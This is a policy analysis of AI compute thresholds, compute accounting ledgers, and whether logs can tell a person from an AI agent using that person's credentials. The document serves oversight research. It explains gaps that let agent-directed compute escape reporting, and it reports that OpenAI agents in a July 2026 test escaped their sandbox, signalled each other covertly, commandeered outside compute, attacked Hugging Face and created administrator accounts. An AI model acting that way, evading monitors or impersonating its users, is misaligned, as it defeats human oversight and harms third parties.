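In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), it also starts at 10^26 operations and would let the Commerce Department adjust the figure. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the largest would hire licensed outside verifiers. Those verifiers would assess the developer's governance, among other things, and could examine how it authorises training runs if the Department's rules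 required it. The duties Restrepo lists do not include sign-off by a named officer.

### McCandlish, Sacks and the 10^25 line

Anthropic has meanwhile argued that 10^26 is too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. These included models that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", a phrase that a commenter quotes from the original post in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. According to the same discussion, McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

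IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, relays McCandlish's reasoning that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. Progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on them, even if training runs hardly grow, and a threshold based on the size of a single run would then miss capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold might newly cover more of its models than of theirs.

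Under SB 53, a developer that trains one model with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, but its smaller models do not count as frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release most of its 2026 models without the report that California requires for frontier models, although it could publish such reports voluntarily.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold. On 17 October 2026, he responded to a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress, with a post that asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes'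 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he added that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations of leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

McCandlish's figures weaken the hundredfold comparison, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some leading ones, exceeded the proposed line by less than a factor of ten. Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. At two dollars per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall as chips improve. A revenue test like California's would exempt most of those companies, so a law could use the lower line without placing its heaviest duties on them.

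On the other side, safety advocates complained that the draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explained that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this explanation, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains.

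California may be the first to adopt the lower threshold. Assembly Bill 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would reduce the state's threshold to 10^25 and place outside evaluators at developers, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). A companion bill would cap the share of compute that developers can devote to AI research.

### Is compute a good first filter?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can in principle check it. They therefore recommend using it to select models for closer examination, not to decide what safeguards a model needs.

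Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and developers can improve a finished model without adding to its training compute by giving it tools or more time to reason. Hooker's recommendations include adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using measures of risk that don't rely on compute alone.

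The Anthropic disclosure supports Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds. A threshold can acceptably catch some harmless models, because an examination will clear them, but a dangerous model below it won't trigger an examination. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update their thresholds and add other criteria over time, so the evidence is a stronger argument against keeping the threshold at 10^26 than against having one.

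California is slow to update which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change this by regulation. Legislators removed that power to address opposition, and also excluded models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

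The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Outside verification has proved difficult in two cases involving Anthropic, where outsiders depended on what the company chose to disclose. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations in the initial training of its Opus 4 models, and concluded after the disclosure that some of them probably fell below 10^26. In 2025, according to Willison (2025), Anthropic volunteered that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If $30 million of that paid for chips at two dollars an hour, training used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and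 below California's.

### Which compute goes unreported?

A cluster of 100,000 chips running all year at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.26 × 10^27 operations. A single training run of 10^26 operations uses about 8 per cent of that. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have received a report on the cluster and on the run, but no account of the other 92 per cent of the computation unless the Bureau asked for one.

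A developer could use the rest for more than 1,100 experiments of 10^24 operations each. Each experiment would be a hundred times too small to report, but together they would use over eleven times as much compute as the run that did qualify. OpenAI already used most of its research compute for experiments in 2024. Experiments are also the work that AI agents can most easily take over, because an agent can start one, read the result and start the next within hours. Because the threshold applies to each run separately, agents could choose every experiment while people chose only the final run, and the reports would describe only the final run.

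SB 53's rule for adding up operations doesn't close this gap. It combines the stages that produced a particular model, so splitting one large run into ten consecutive parts would not lower the total. But it leaves out experiments that only helped the developer choose a design, because they did not train the final model.

The count of training compute leaves out almost all inference. The exceptions are the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning and, in the EU, the inference used to generate practice material. The compute that runs AI agents is therefore left out too. If a developer assigned 20,000 chips to agents that plan and run its research, no training threshold would apply to those chips, however long they ran, because they would be serving a finished model.

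The five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the global total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Some of the rest is used to rank videos or train small models that nobody needs to report. But if a capable model now takes only a few times 10^25 operations, more owners have enough hardware to train one. The writer backslashN draws a similar conclusion about international agreements that rely on verifying compute, which assume that inspectors can find every cluster large enough to matter.

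Agents can also obtain compute that no one assigned to them. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), they "commandeered outside computing resources" on the way and took 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. None of this was a training run, so even a complete register of training runs would have omitted it.

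McCandlish cites the break-in as a case that regulation missed because of the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 does require incident reports only for frontier models, and merely encourages them for others. But a lower threshold might not have been enough, because a critical safety incident must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in might have met the deception test, but a legal dispute over whether it did could have outlasted the 15 days the law allows for reporting.

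### What a report shows about a company's decision

The six-month forecast was the most informative part of the 2024 proposal for anyone interested in decisions. A company that listed a run in April and started it in September would have left dated evidence of planning months ahead. If instead its April notice had listed no runs up to October, and its July notice had listed one that began in June, someone or something would have decided on the run between April and June, and the Bureau would have known which weeks to ask about. A scheduler's log entry records only when a job started, so it could not show by itself how far ahead the run was planned.

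The EU's two-week deadline relies on a similar idea. According to the AI Act's recitals, training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a provider can tell before training ends whether it will exceed the compute threshold. That is realistic when managers reserve a cluster for a month, but less so when an agent has a standing budget and keeps extending a model's reinforcement learning as long as the scores improve. The total could then exceed the threshold without a planning meeting, and the provider's notice to the Commission would look the same as any other.

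A report on a run is therefore reasonable evidence that the company, as an organisation, committed its hardware to a particular model, but poor evidence of how it decided to do so. The only person the 2024 proposal was sure to involve was whoever sent the email, probably someone in a legal or compliance department who had no part in choosing the run.

Some newer proposals depend on the information that is missing. In November 2026, California's government recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) defines as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Neither a count of operations nor a start date can establish whether there was human input. An official applying such a cap would need to know who proposed the successor's design, who examined it,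 and whether anyone at the company could have rejected it.

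## Can all of a developer's compute be accounted for by purpose?

Anyone trying to establish who directs AI research needs to know how much research there is, and reports on large training runs leave most of it out. Compute accounting would fill that gap by tracking, in a standard way, how much compute an organisation has and what it uses each part for. The accounts would include experiments too small to report and the chips that run finished models for customers or for the developer's own AI agents.

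Jackson, Elmgren, Feldgoise and Critch proposed common standards for compute accounting in a 2022 article for CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University. Many large companies already logged their compute by project, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave cloud customers tools to track their spending. But companies had no shared method, and divisions of the same company sometimes kept records differently. The article contrasts this with financial accounting, where a company that banks with several institutions can still combine its income and spending in one set of books, under the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles that American companies follow.

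Under the proposal, cloud providers would issue usage reports in a single format, and the main lines of a company's compute accounts would be comparable across industries. The article argues mainly that standard accounts could help organisations manage their compute budgets better and help outsiders oversee AI more responsibly. They would also help researchers measure energy use and study who has access to compute, and help developers decide which models are large enough to need extra testing. The article proposes that the standards bodies NIST, ISO and IEEE start from the methods that large companies already use. It also notes that developers who publish figures for a final training run usually leave out the earlier runs.

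Compute accounts lack the common unit that financial accounts have. An H100 does about as much work in an hour as an older A100 does in three, so a ledger in chip-hours needs either a separate line for each type of chip or a conversion rate. A ledger in operations needs to include the precision of the arithmetic. Engineers can agree on these conversions more easily than on what a job was for.

### Accounts, quotas and charged hours

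Shared research clusters already keep ledgers of this kind because many groups compete for the same machines. One such cluster is DeltaAI, run by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. According to NCSA's *Job Accounting*, DeltaAI charges projects by the hour for use of a GH200, an Nvidia chip that combines a GPU with a general-purpose processor. Each project has an account with a deposit of hours, a million in NCSA's example, and its jobs draw down the balance. If the balance is too small for a job, the scheduler holds the job in the queue, and the project's lead researcher has to apply for more hours through the system that handled the original proposal.

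That application may be stronger evidence of human direction than the thousands of job entries before it, because it shows that a named person asked for more of a limited resource on a known date. Users don't have to write such applications on a cluster without firm limits.

Charges depend on what a job reserves, which can be far more than it uses. A DeltaAI machine holds four GH200s, so a job that reserves a whole machine for an hour is charged four GPU-hours even if three of the chips do nothing. A job that needs one GPU but requests 200 gigabytes of memory is charged for two, because each chip comes with 120 gigabytes. Refunds can also make the total charge understate use. NCSA considers them for jobs that failed for reasons outside the user's control, and a refunded job may have kept its chips busy for days.

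Slurm, the scheduler described earlier, attaches each job to an account, but whoever submits the job chooses which one. In *Introducing managed accounting for AWS Parallel Computing Service*, Torabi, Mathur and Ihli describe this choice in Amazon's hosted version, which they recommend to organisations that want to know "who did what" on a cluster. In their example, a user who belongs to both a physics project and a chemistry project selects the account with an option in the job submission command. The software can check that the user belongs to the physics project, but not that the job has anything to do with physics. An AI agent with access to both accounts could submit the job under whichever one had hours left.

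These ledgers clearly show who consumes the most. In another of the Amazon examples, a monthly report shows a single project, and one user in particular, taking 42 per cent of a cluster's resources. A manager who sees that figure has a reason to ask what the work is for. But the records may not last. Amazon charges for storing them and lets the customer set how long to keep them, so a company can save a little money by deleting them early.

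### What can a provider infer from outside?

A developer's own labels need an independent check. When the developer rents its compute, the cloud provider can do part of that check without reading any code or data.

The size of a workload is easier to establish than its purpose. Heim and colleagues distinguish theoretical estimates of size from empirical ones. For a theoretical estimate, the provider uses billing data to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours rented and an assumed rate of utilisation. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. The invoice is therefore enough to rule out training a 10^26-operation model on those chips, but not a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

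For the empirical estimate, the provider uses counters on the chips to measure how many instructions they executed, and other instruments to measure data traffic and electricity use. Power rises sharply when a chip starts working but not in proportion to the work, so the provider has to calibrate the measurement for each device. Even an exact count of operations gives only an upper limit on the size of any one model, because some of the operations may have been used for something else.

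The provider infers the type of work from patterns in chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between machines and little internet traffic. When a model is serving customers, the load rises and falls with demand, and the answers go outside the data center. A customer could disguise some of the main signals more easily than others.

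| Signal | What it helps to establish | How a customer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered and hours rented | The largest job that was possible | Hardly at all, with a single provider |
| Power draw | How hard the chips worked, and perhaps whether they were training or serving a model | By running inefficiently, at substantial cost |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines worked on the same job | By using a slower method of training |
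| Traffic into and out of the cluster | Whether the job served outside users or worked with machines elsewhere | By adding or rerouting traffic |

Providers often already collect such data to tune their services, as the paper's six interviews with commercial providers confirmed. Under the paper's suggested procedure, the customer declares the purpose of a large workload, software compares the declaration with the signals, and staff follow up on unclear cases.

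The test results behind this idea are encouraging but old. In 2022, researchers trained a classifier on data from more than 3,000 GPU workloads on an MIT cluster, and it distinguished ten model architectures with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that a classifier would be as accurate in commercial data centres. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware and probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Identifying a workload's architecture also doesn't establish its purpose, since a developer can train and serve a model with the same architecture.

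When the workloads being sought are rare, even a 5 per cent error rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a provider hosts 1,000 large workloads, of which ten are frontier training runs, a classifier that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will raise about 50 false alarms and at most ten correct ones, so staff would have to question about five innocent customers for each one they were looking for.

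Reinforcement learning makes the patterns harder to interpret, because chips generating attempts behave as they do during inference. If the attempts involve web searches, traffic also leaves the cluster. Heim and colleagues warned that the patterns would change with training methods. A provider that relied on the 2024 pattern could mistake much of a developer's reinforcement learning for inference run for customers.

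Some differences in purpose don't show up in measurements of chip, power and network use. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests can produce the same measurements as training it to write better code.

Customers might also split a run among providers. Heim and colleagues thought this impractical if the threshold sat just above existing models, because the next generation would need about ten times as much compute and therefore more than ten providers. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations weakens this argument, since the developer of such a model would not need to split the run. Heim and colleagues also suggested a better safeguard, which is for providers to monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer who trains part of a model at one provider and continues at the next may stay below the limit at each, but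 will still use compute at an unusually high rate.

None of this helps much when the developer owns the data centre. The provider is then part of the same company, and Heim and colleagues say this creates unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower protections and, if necessary, direct inspections by the regulator.

### Reconciling a million chips

The entries in a complete ledger should add up to the developer's total capacity, which allows a check that a report on a single run does not. One million H100s provide 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A hypothetical developer's ledger for that month might look like this.

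| Line | Million chip-hours | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 720 | Hardware inventory, multiplied by 720 hours |
| Jobs | 650 | The scheduler's records |
| Idle or under repair | 40 | Maintenance tickets and power meters |
| Unexplained | 30 | What remains |

The unexplained hours are only 4 per cent of the total, but they are equivalent to about 42,000 chips running all month. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations. That is enough to train a model with four times the EU's training-compute threshold, but it is below California's.

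The gap may have an ordinary explanation. Slurm's default report leaves out the hours that restarted jobs used before their latest restart, so an analyst who relied on it would miss them. Engineers may have tested machines without going through the scheduler, or a job may have run across the end of the month. An investigator should rule these out before suspecting a hidden project.

The check is only as reliable as its figures are independent. If the same team calculates idle time by subtracting job hours from capacity, the totals will match every month, whatever the chips were doing. Power meters help because they don't depend on the scheduler. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 42,000 of them running near full power would use close to 30 megawatts, and anyone who had recorded them as idle would have to explain the electricity use. For rented chips, the provider's invoice gives an outside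 figure for capacity, and this is where CSET's single reporting format would save the most work.

One per cent of this developer's capacity is 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 10^25 operations. The developer's records would therefore have to account for all but 1 per cent of its capacity to rule out a hidden training run at the EU's threshold. Ruling out a hidden experiment of 10^24 operations would require accounting for all but 0.1 per cent, which seems unrealistic for a fleet whose machines fail and restart every day.

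A developer's compute records can also add up and still misstate what the compute was used for. If 5 per cent of the 650 million job hours carried a false label, about 32 million hours would be misclassified, more than the whole gap, and the total would not change. Reconciliation finds compute missing from the records, but an auditor has to inspect the jobs themselves to find compute recorded under the wrong purpose.

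### California's proposed monthly reports

California may soon require such a ledger. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), the companion bill that would cap research compute. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) mentions only safety work and advancing capabilities. The customer category is useful because without it nobody could reconcile a report with the developer's total capacity.

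The reports would support limits imposed by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which could cap compute for building more capable systems, set a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation, and delay a developer's internal use of models that automate AI research. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. According to Focal News, it would review the cap and the delay every quarter, and Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them. The legislature has not yet considered the bill.

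The case for a common minimum rests on competition. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said at the launch that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind". A developer that moved a tenth of its chips to safety work on its own would put itself at a disadvantage, whereas a common minimum would bind its rivals too. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because AI systems that improve themselves could be less than a year away, and says that a year ago the risk of clumsy enforcement would have kept him from endorsing it.

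There is little public information on how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, but the estimate has no separate figure for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI over the following four years. Outsiders had no accounts of its compute use to check whether it kept the pledge. Verified monthly reports would have let them follow its progress, at least roughly.

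#### Trade secrets

Developers could object that the reports would expose their plans. A single month's percentages reveal little, but a monthly series might show the research share jumping when a large training run began, and competitors would notice. The objection has some force, though some competitors already have part of this information. Anthropic rents compute from Google and SpaceX, which both develop competing models and know from their own invoices how much it uses. A law could also protect the timing of training runs by requiring that only rounded shares be published, after a delay, while evaluators see the current figures in confidence.

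#### Disputed categories

Separating the three purposes is harder. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Testing whether a model can break into computers is a safety measure, but the results also show developers what to improve. When a company's engineers use its own model to write training code, the chips are serving a user who is doing research.

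These choices can change the published figures considerably. Suppose a developer reports that 45 per cent of its compute goes to research, 5 per cent to risk mitigation and 50 per cent to customers. If it reclassifies instruction training that uses 6 per cent of its compute as risk mitigation, that share rises to 11 per cent even though the developer has done no additional safety work.

Financial accounting has partly solved a similar problem. Companies disagree about which spending counts as research, particularly where research earns a tax credit, so accountants use written definitions, must apply them consistently and disclose any change. Under similar rules for compute, trends would be more reliable than levels. If the definitions stayed the same, a doubling of the safety share would be informative even if those definitions were arbitrary. California could also add a fourth line for work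 that serves two purposes, so that developers would not have to assign it to only one.

#### Relabelling

Besides honest disputes over categories, a cap on research gives developers a reason to mislabel jobs deliberately. A cloud provider could detect only crude cases from its signals, such as a huge pretraining run labelled as customer service. An evaluator with access to the code and data could do much better by sampling jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours. If 5 per cent of the hours were falsely labelled, a sample of 100 draws would include at least one false entry more than 99 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were, the chance would be about 63 per cent. These figures assume that the evaluator recognises a false label on seeing the job, which is difficult where the categories are disputed. Such expert review is also expensive, and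 Becker said that the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided.

Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, supports other parts of the bill but worries about caps set as a share of compute. One problem with such caps is that a developer can raise its allowance by growing. Under a cap of 40 per cent, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 for research. If it bought another 500,000 to serve customers, it could use 600,000 for research, even though the research had become no safer. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this but would ignore differences in efficiency between developers.

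### A name for each entry

Mowshowitz describes the cap as a limit on AI research and development in general. If so, officials could enforce it without establishing whether a person or a model had designed the next system, because both kinds of work would count. But the reports would not show whether humans had directed the work, because experiments that a research committee debated would appear on the same line as experiments that an agent started overnight.

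A compute ledger could still help measure how much work agents start. Counting jobs is misleading when one takes five minutes on a single chip and another takes 100,000 chips for a month. If the records showed each job's chip-hours and whether an agent started it, a developer could report the share of its research compute that agents initiated.

One more column in the ledger could identify who approved the compute. Nobody can approve thousands of jobs a day individually, but a developer with 300 research projects could record who approved each project, when, and for how many hours, and link every job to that approval. Firm limits would make the column more informative, because someone would have to request more hours when a project ran out, as researchers do on DeltaAI. If an agent extended its own budget, the ledger would show hours without a matching approval.

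Even a perfectly reconciled ledger shows only what a developer used its compute for, unless it also has a column naming who approved each use. With a name for every chip-hour, an investigator can ask the approvers what they knew about each project when they approved it.

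## Can the logs tell a person from a program acting in that person's name?

The approver's name in a compute ledger usually comes from a login system, which can only check credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens. If an AI agent uses an engineer's credential, the system will normally record the engineer's name.

### One log entry, four possible events

Starting a job on a cluster usually leaves one entry in the access log of the machine that receives the request and another in the scheduler's records, such as the Slurm entry described earlier. The access log entry contains the credential, the time and the network address the request came from. An investigator matches the two entries by user name and time.

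*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who is asking, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. A job request has to pass both checks, but neither normally tests whether a human is making it.

Suppose a log entry shows that a job started on 64 GPUs at 2 a.m. under the user name of an engineer, Ines. At least four events could have produced that entry.

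| What happened | User name in the log | Address in the log | Where better evidence might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines typed the command at home | ines | Her laptop | Her own account of the evening |
| A pipeline that Ines scheduled in March submitted the job | ines, or a service account | A company server | The pipeline's code and timetable |
| An AI agent on Ines's laptop used her login | ines | Her laptop | The agent's transcript |
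| That agent started another agent, which submitted the job | ines | Her laptop, or wherever the other agent runs | Both agents' transcripts, if anyone kept them |

The pipeline is easy to recognise if it has its own service account, but Ines may have scheduled it under her own name because that was quicker. The two agents are harder to recognise because their commands and resource requests can be exactly what Ines would have typed.

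Timing offers some clues but isn't conclusive. A pipeline tends to start at the same minute every night, and an agent may submit a new job seconds after the last one finishes. But a person can write a ten-line script that does the same, and an agent that waits for its user to return each morning will submit its jobs during office hours. If a user had to touch a physical security key to log in, the log is good evidence that someone was at the laptop when the session began, but it doesn't show whether that person or an agent submitted the jobs over the next eight hours.

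NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards institute, warns that agents running under a user's local account can impersonate the user, which undermines non-repudiation. Non-repudiation means that a record prevents people from credibly denying what they did. Without it, an engineer can blame an agent for a forbidden training run the engineer started, and can't prove it when the agent did start the run.

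### Impersonation and delegation

The agent on Ines's laptop could instead carry a credential that identifies it. OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, lets a calendar app read someone's appointments without knowing their password. The app holds a token, a piece of data, typically signed, that a service accepts as evidence of whom the app represents and what it may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out how a program can exchange one token for another to act for someone else.

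Under impersonation, the program receives some or all of the person's rights, and a service can't tell from the token which of them is acting. Under delegation, the program keeps a separate identity, and the token identifies both the person and the program.

Whether the new token names the program as well as the person depends partly on the program's request. The program must send a subject token, which represents the person it is acting for, and may also send an actor token, which represents the program itself. If it sends both, the authorisation server can issue a token whose "sub" field names the person and whose "act" field names the program, provided the server's operator has chosen to allow this. Without an actor token, delegation is impossible, and the new token names only the person.

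The table shows how a log might record the 2 a.m. job in each case, if a planning agent had started the training agent that submitted it. The entries are invented, because the standard covers tokens and not logs. A real cluster's logs would show the actor only if its engineers had configured the software to copy the token's "act" field into them.

| Log field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
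| Time | 02:00:07 | 02:00:07 |
| Subject ("sub") | ines | ines |
| Current actor ("act") | (none) | training-agent-14 |
| Earlier actor (nested "act") | (none) | planning-agent-3 |
| Command | run train.sh | run train.sh |
| Resources | 64 GPUs | 64 GPUs |

The left entry is identical to the one Ines would have produced by typing the command. The right entry gives an investigator two agents to examine and a person to interview. Each time an agent passes the work on, the server can nest the existing "act" field inside a new one, so the most deeply nested name belongs to the earliest actor.

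This history is meant as evidence, not as a control. Under the standard, a service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, not earlier actors. A cluster following this rule could not reject the job on the grounds that planning-agent-3 appears in the chain, even if the company had banned that agent the day before.

The "act" field also doesn't have to indicate what kind of thing the actor is. In one of the standard's examples, the actor is admin@example.com, which could be a person or a script. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors and classify them by type, which it says existing specifications lack. Without a type label, an investigator would need a separate register to confirm that "training-agent-14" is an AI agent, and a less descriptive name would give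 no hint of it.

Another field, "may_act", identifies a party that is allowed to act for the person. It comes closest to an approval record, but the approval applies to an actor rather than a job. The approval could be months old when the agent submits a workload that Ines has never heard of. Binding an approval to a particular job requires additional cryptography.

A program can also keep acting in a person's name after that person withdraws permission. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the old token doesn't automatically cancel the new one. The standard's sample tokens expire after a minute or an hour, which limits the problem, but the standard also allows renewable tokens for work that continues when the user is absent. If Ines withdrew her agent's access at 6 p.m. and the site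 had not arranged for cancellations to carry over to new tokens, a job the agent started at 2 a.m. could still be logged under her name.

### How shared accounts break the chain

Delegation can be traced back to a person only if each program has its own identity, and many programs share one. Suppose twelve engineers and thirty agents all submit jobs through a service account called "cluster-train". A job logged under that name could have come from any of the 42. If somebody has pasted the account's key into a file that the whole company can open, almost any person or program in the company could have submitted it.

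Keys of this kind are common because they are the fastest way to get an agent working. As NIST points out, a fixed key does not prove who is using it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post describes giving agents one's personal or work credentials as "a common pattern".

Ownership records can also be out of date. An engineer might create a service account in 2023 for a weekly test, move to another company in 2025, and still be the account's registered owner in 2026, when an agent finds the key and uses it to run experiments. The record would lead to the engineer, who had no part in the decision to run them.

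The usual remedy is to give every program its own short-lived credential. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists several existing standards that could help, including SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running software. If each workload had a separate identity, the log would point to one program during one short period. The company would still have to keep an up-to-date list of who is responsible for each program.

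That list gets complicated when several people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. If Ines and a colleague both authorised an agent and Ines later withdrew, the agent could continue under the colleague's authority. If the log recorded only the original sponsor, and that was Ines, it would then show the wrong person.

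### Proposals for agent identity

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about it, partly because an investigator might otherwise not know whom to investigate after an incident. A follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), extended the idea to shared systems for attributing an agent's actions to the agent, its user or someone else, and for detecting and remedying harm.

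An identifier for an agent doesn't establish that its user authorised a given action. South and colleagues propose a scheme called authenticated delegation to establish this. The user issues a digital authorisation, cryptographically tied to the user's identity, which can state the agent's identifier, the limits on the agent and the tasks it may do. A service dealing with the agent should then be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs. The scheme builds on OAuth and a related login standard, so companies could adopt it without replacing their existing systems.

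On a compute cluster, this would fill in the label missing from the "act" field and connect the entry to a person. The strength of that connection depends on the kind of identity used for the person. South and colleagues would accept an ordinary email account, a user account at work or a more robust digital identity. If an agent controls the email account, the entry is connected only to the agent.

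They also want users to write permissions in ordinary language, which software would translate into exact rules. If Ines wrote "run small experiments on the test cluster this week", the software would have to define "small". *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that the choice of scope may depend on a model, although cryptography can prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received. The log might therefore show a valid permission from Ines with limits that a model chose.

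NIST took up the question in February 2026 with the draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The planned project would help organisations distinguish agents from humans, link agents to specific users and log what agents do. NIST asks the public how to make logs of agents' actions and intentions tamper-proof, and how to bind those actions "back to human authorization". The paper covers agents inside an enterprise, including those that develop and deploy software, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

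The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November. The project has no finished guide yet. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge of the work, offers a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still inviting more.

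Adoption is uneven. OAuth is widely used, and the Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting AI models to tools, uses it as the main way to authorise agents. But an agent can use OAuth and still impersonate its user, so its wide use is poor evidence that logs name agents. McGuinness's proposal for labelling actors was one person's draft, and the April version expired on 1 November 2026. NIST reports that many vendors are building registries and credentials for agents, but gives no figure for how many organisations use them or how many still let agents share human logins. The well-documented July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows what one leading AI developer had in place.

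### What OpenAI and METR could reconstruct

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI ran on tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, but some found a way to exchange messages through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

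People had ordered the evaluation, though, and the agents went beyond their tasks during it. An initiation record would correctly lead to the staff who launched the evaluation, and it would look much like the record of a run in which every agent had stayed within its task.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff responded on 20 July by shutting down six pods (units in which a cluster runs software) and deleting 22 administrator accounts, all created by models. An investigator who found one of those accounts in a log might reasonably have assumed that it belonged to a human administrator.

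#### Matching records between two companies

According to OpenAI's technical report, many research workloads shared a login for the package service by design, so an entry under that login could not by itself identify the agent or task responsible. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face but weeks after agents had begun leaving each other messages.

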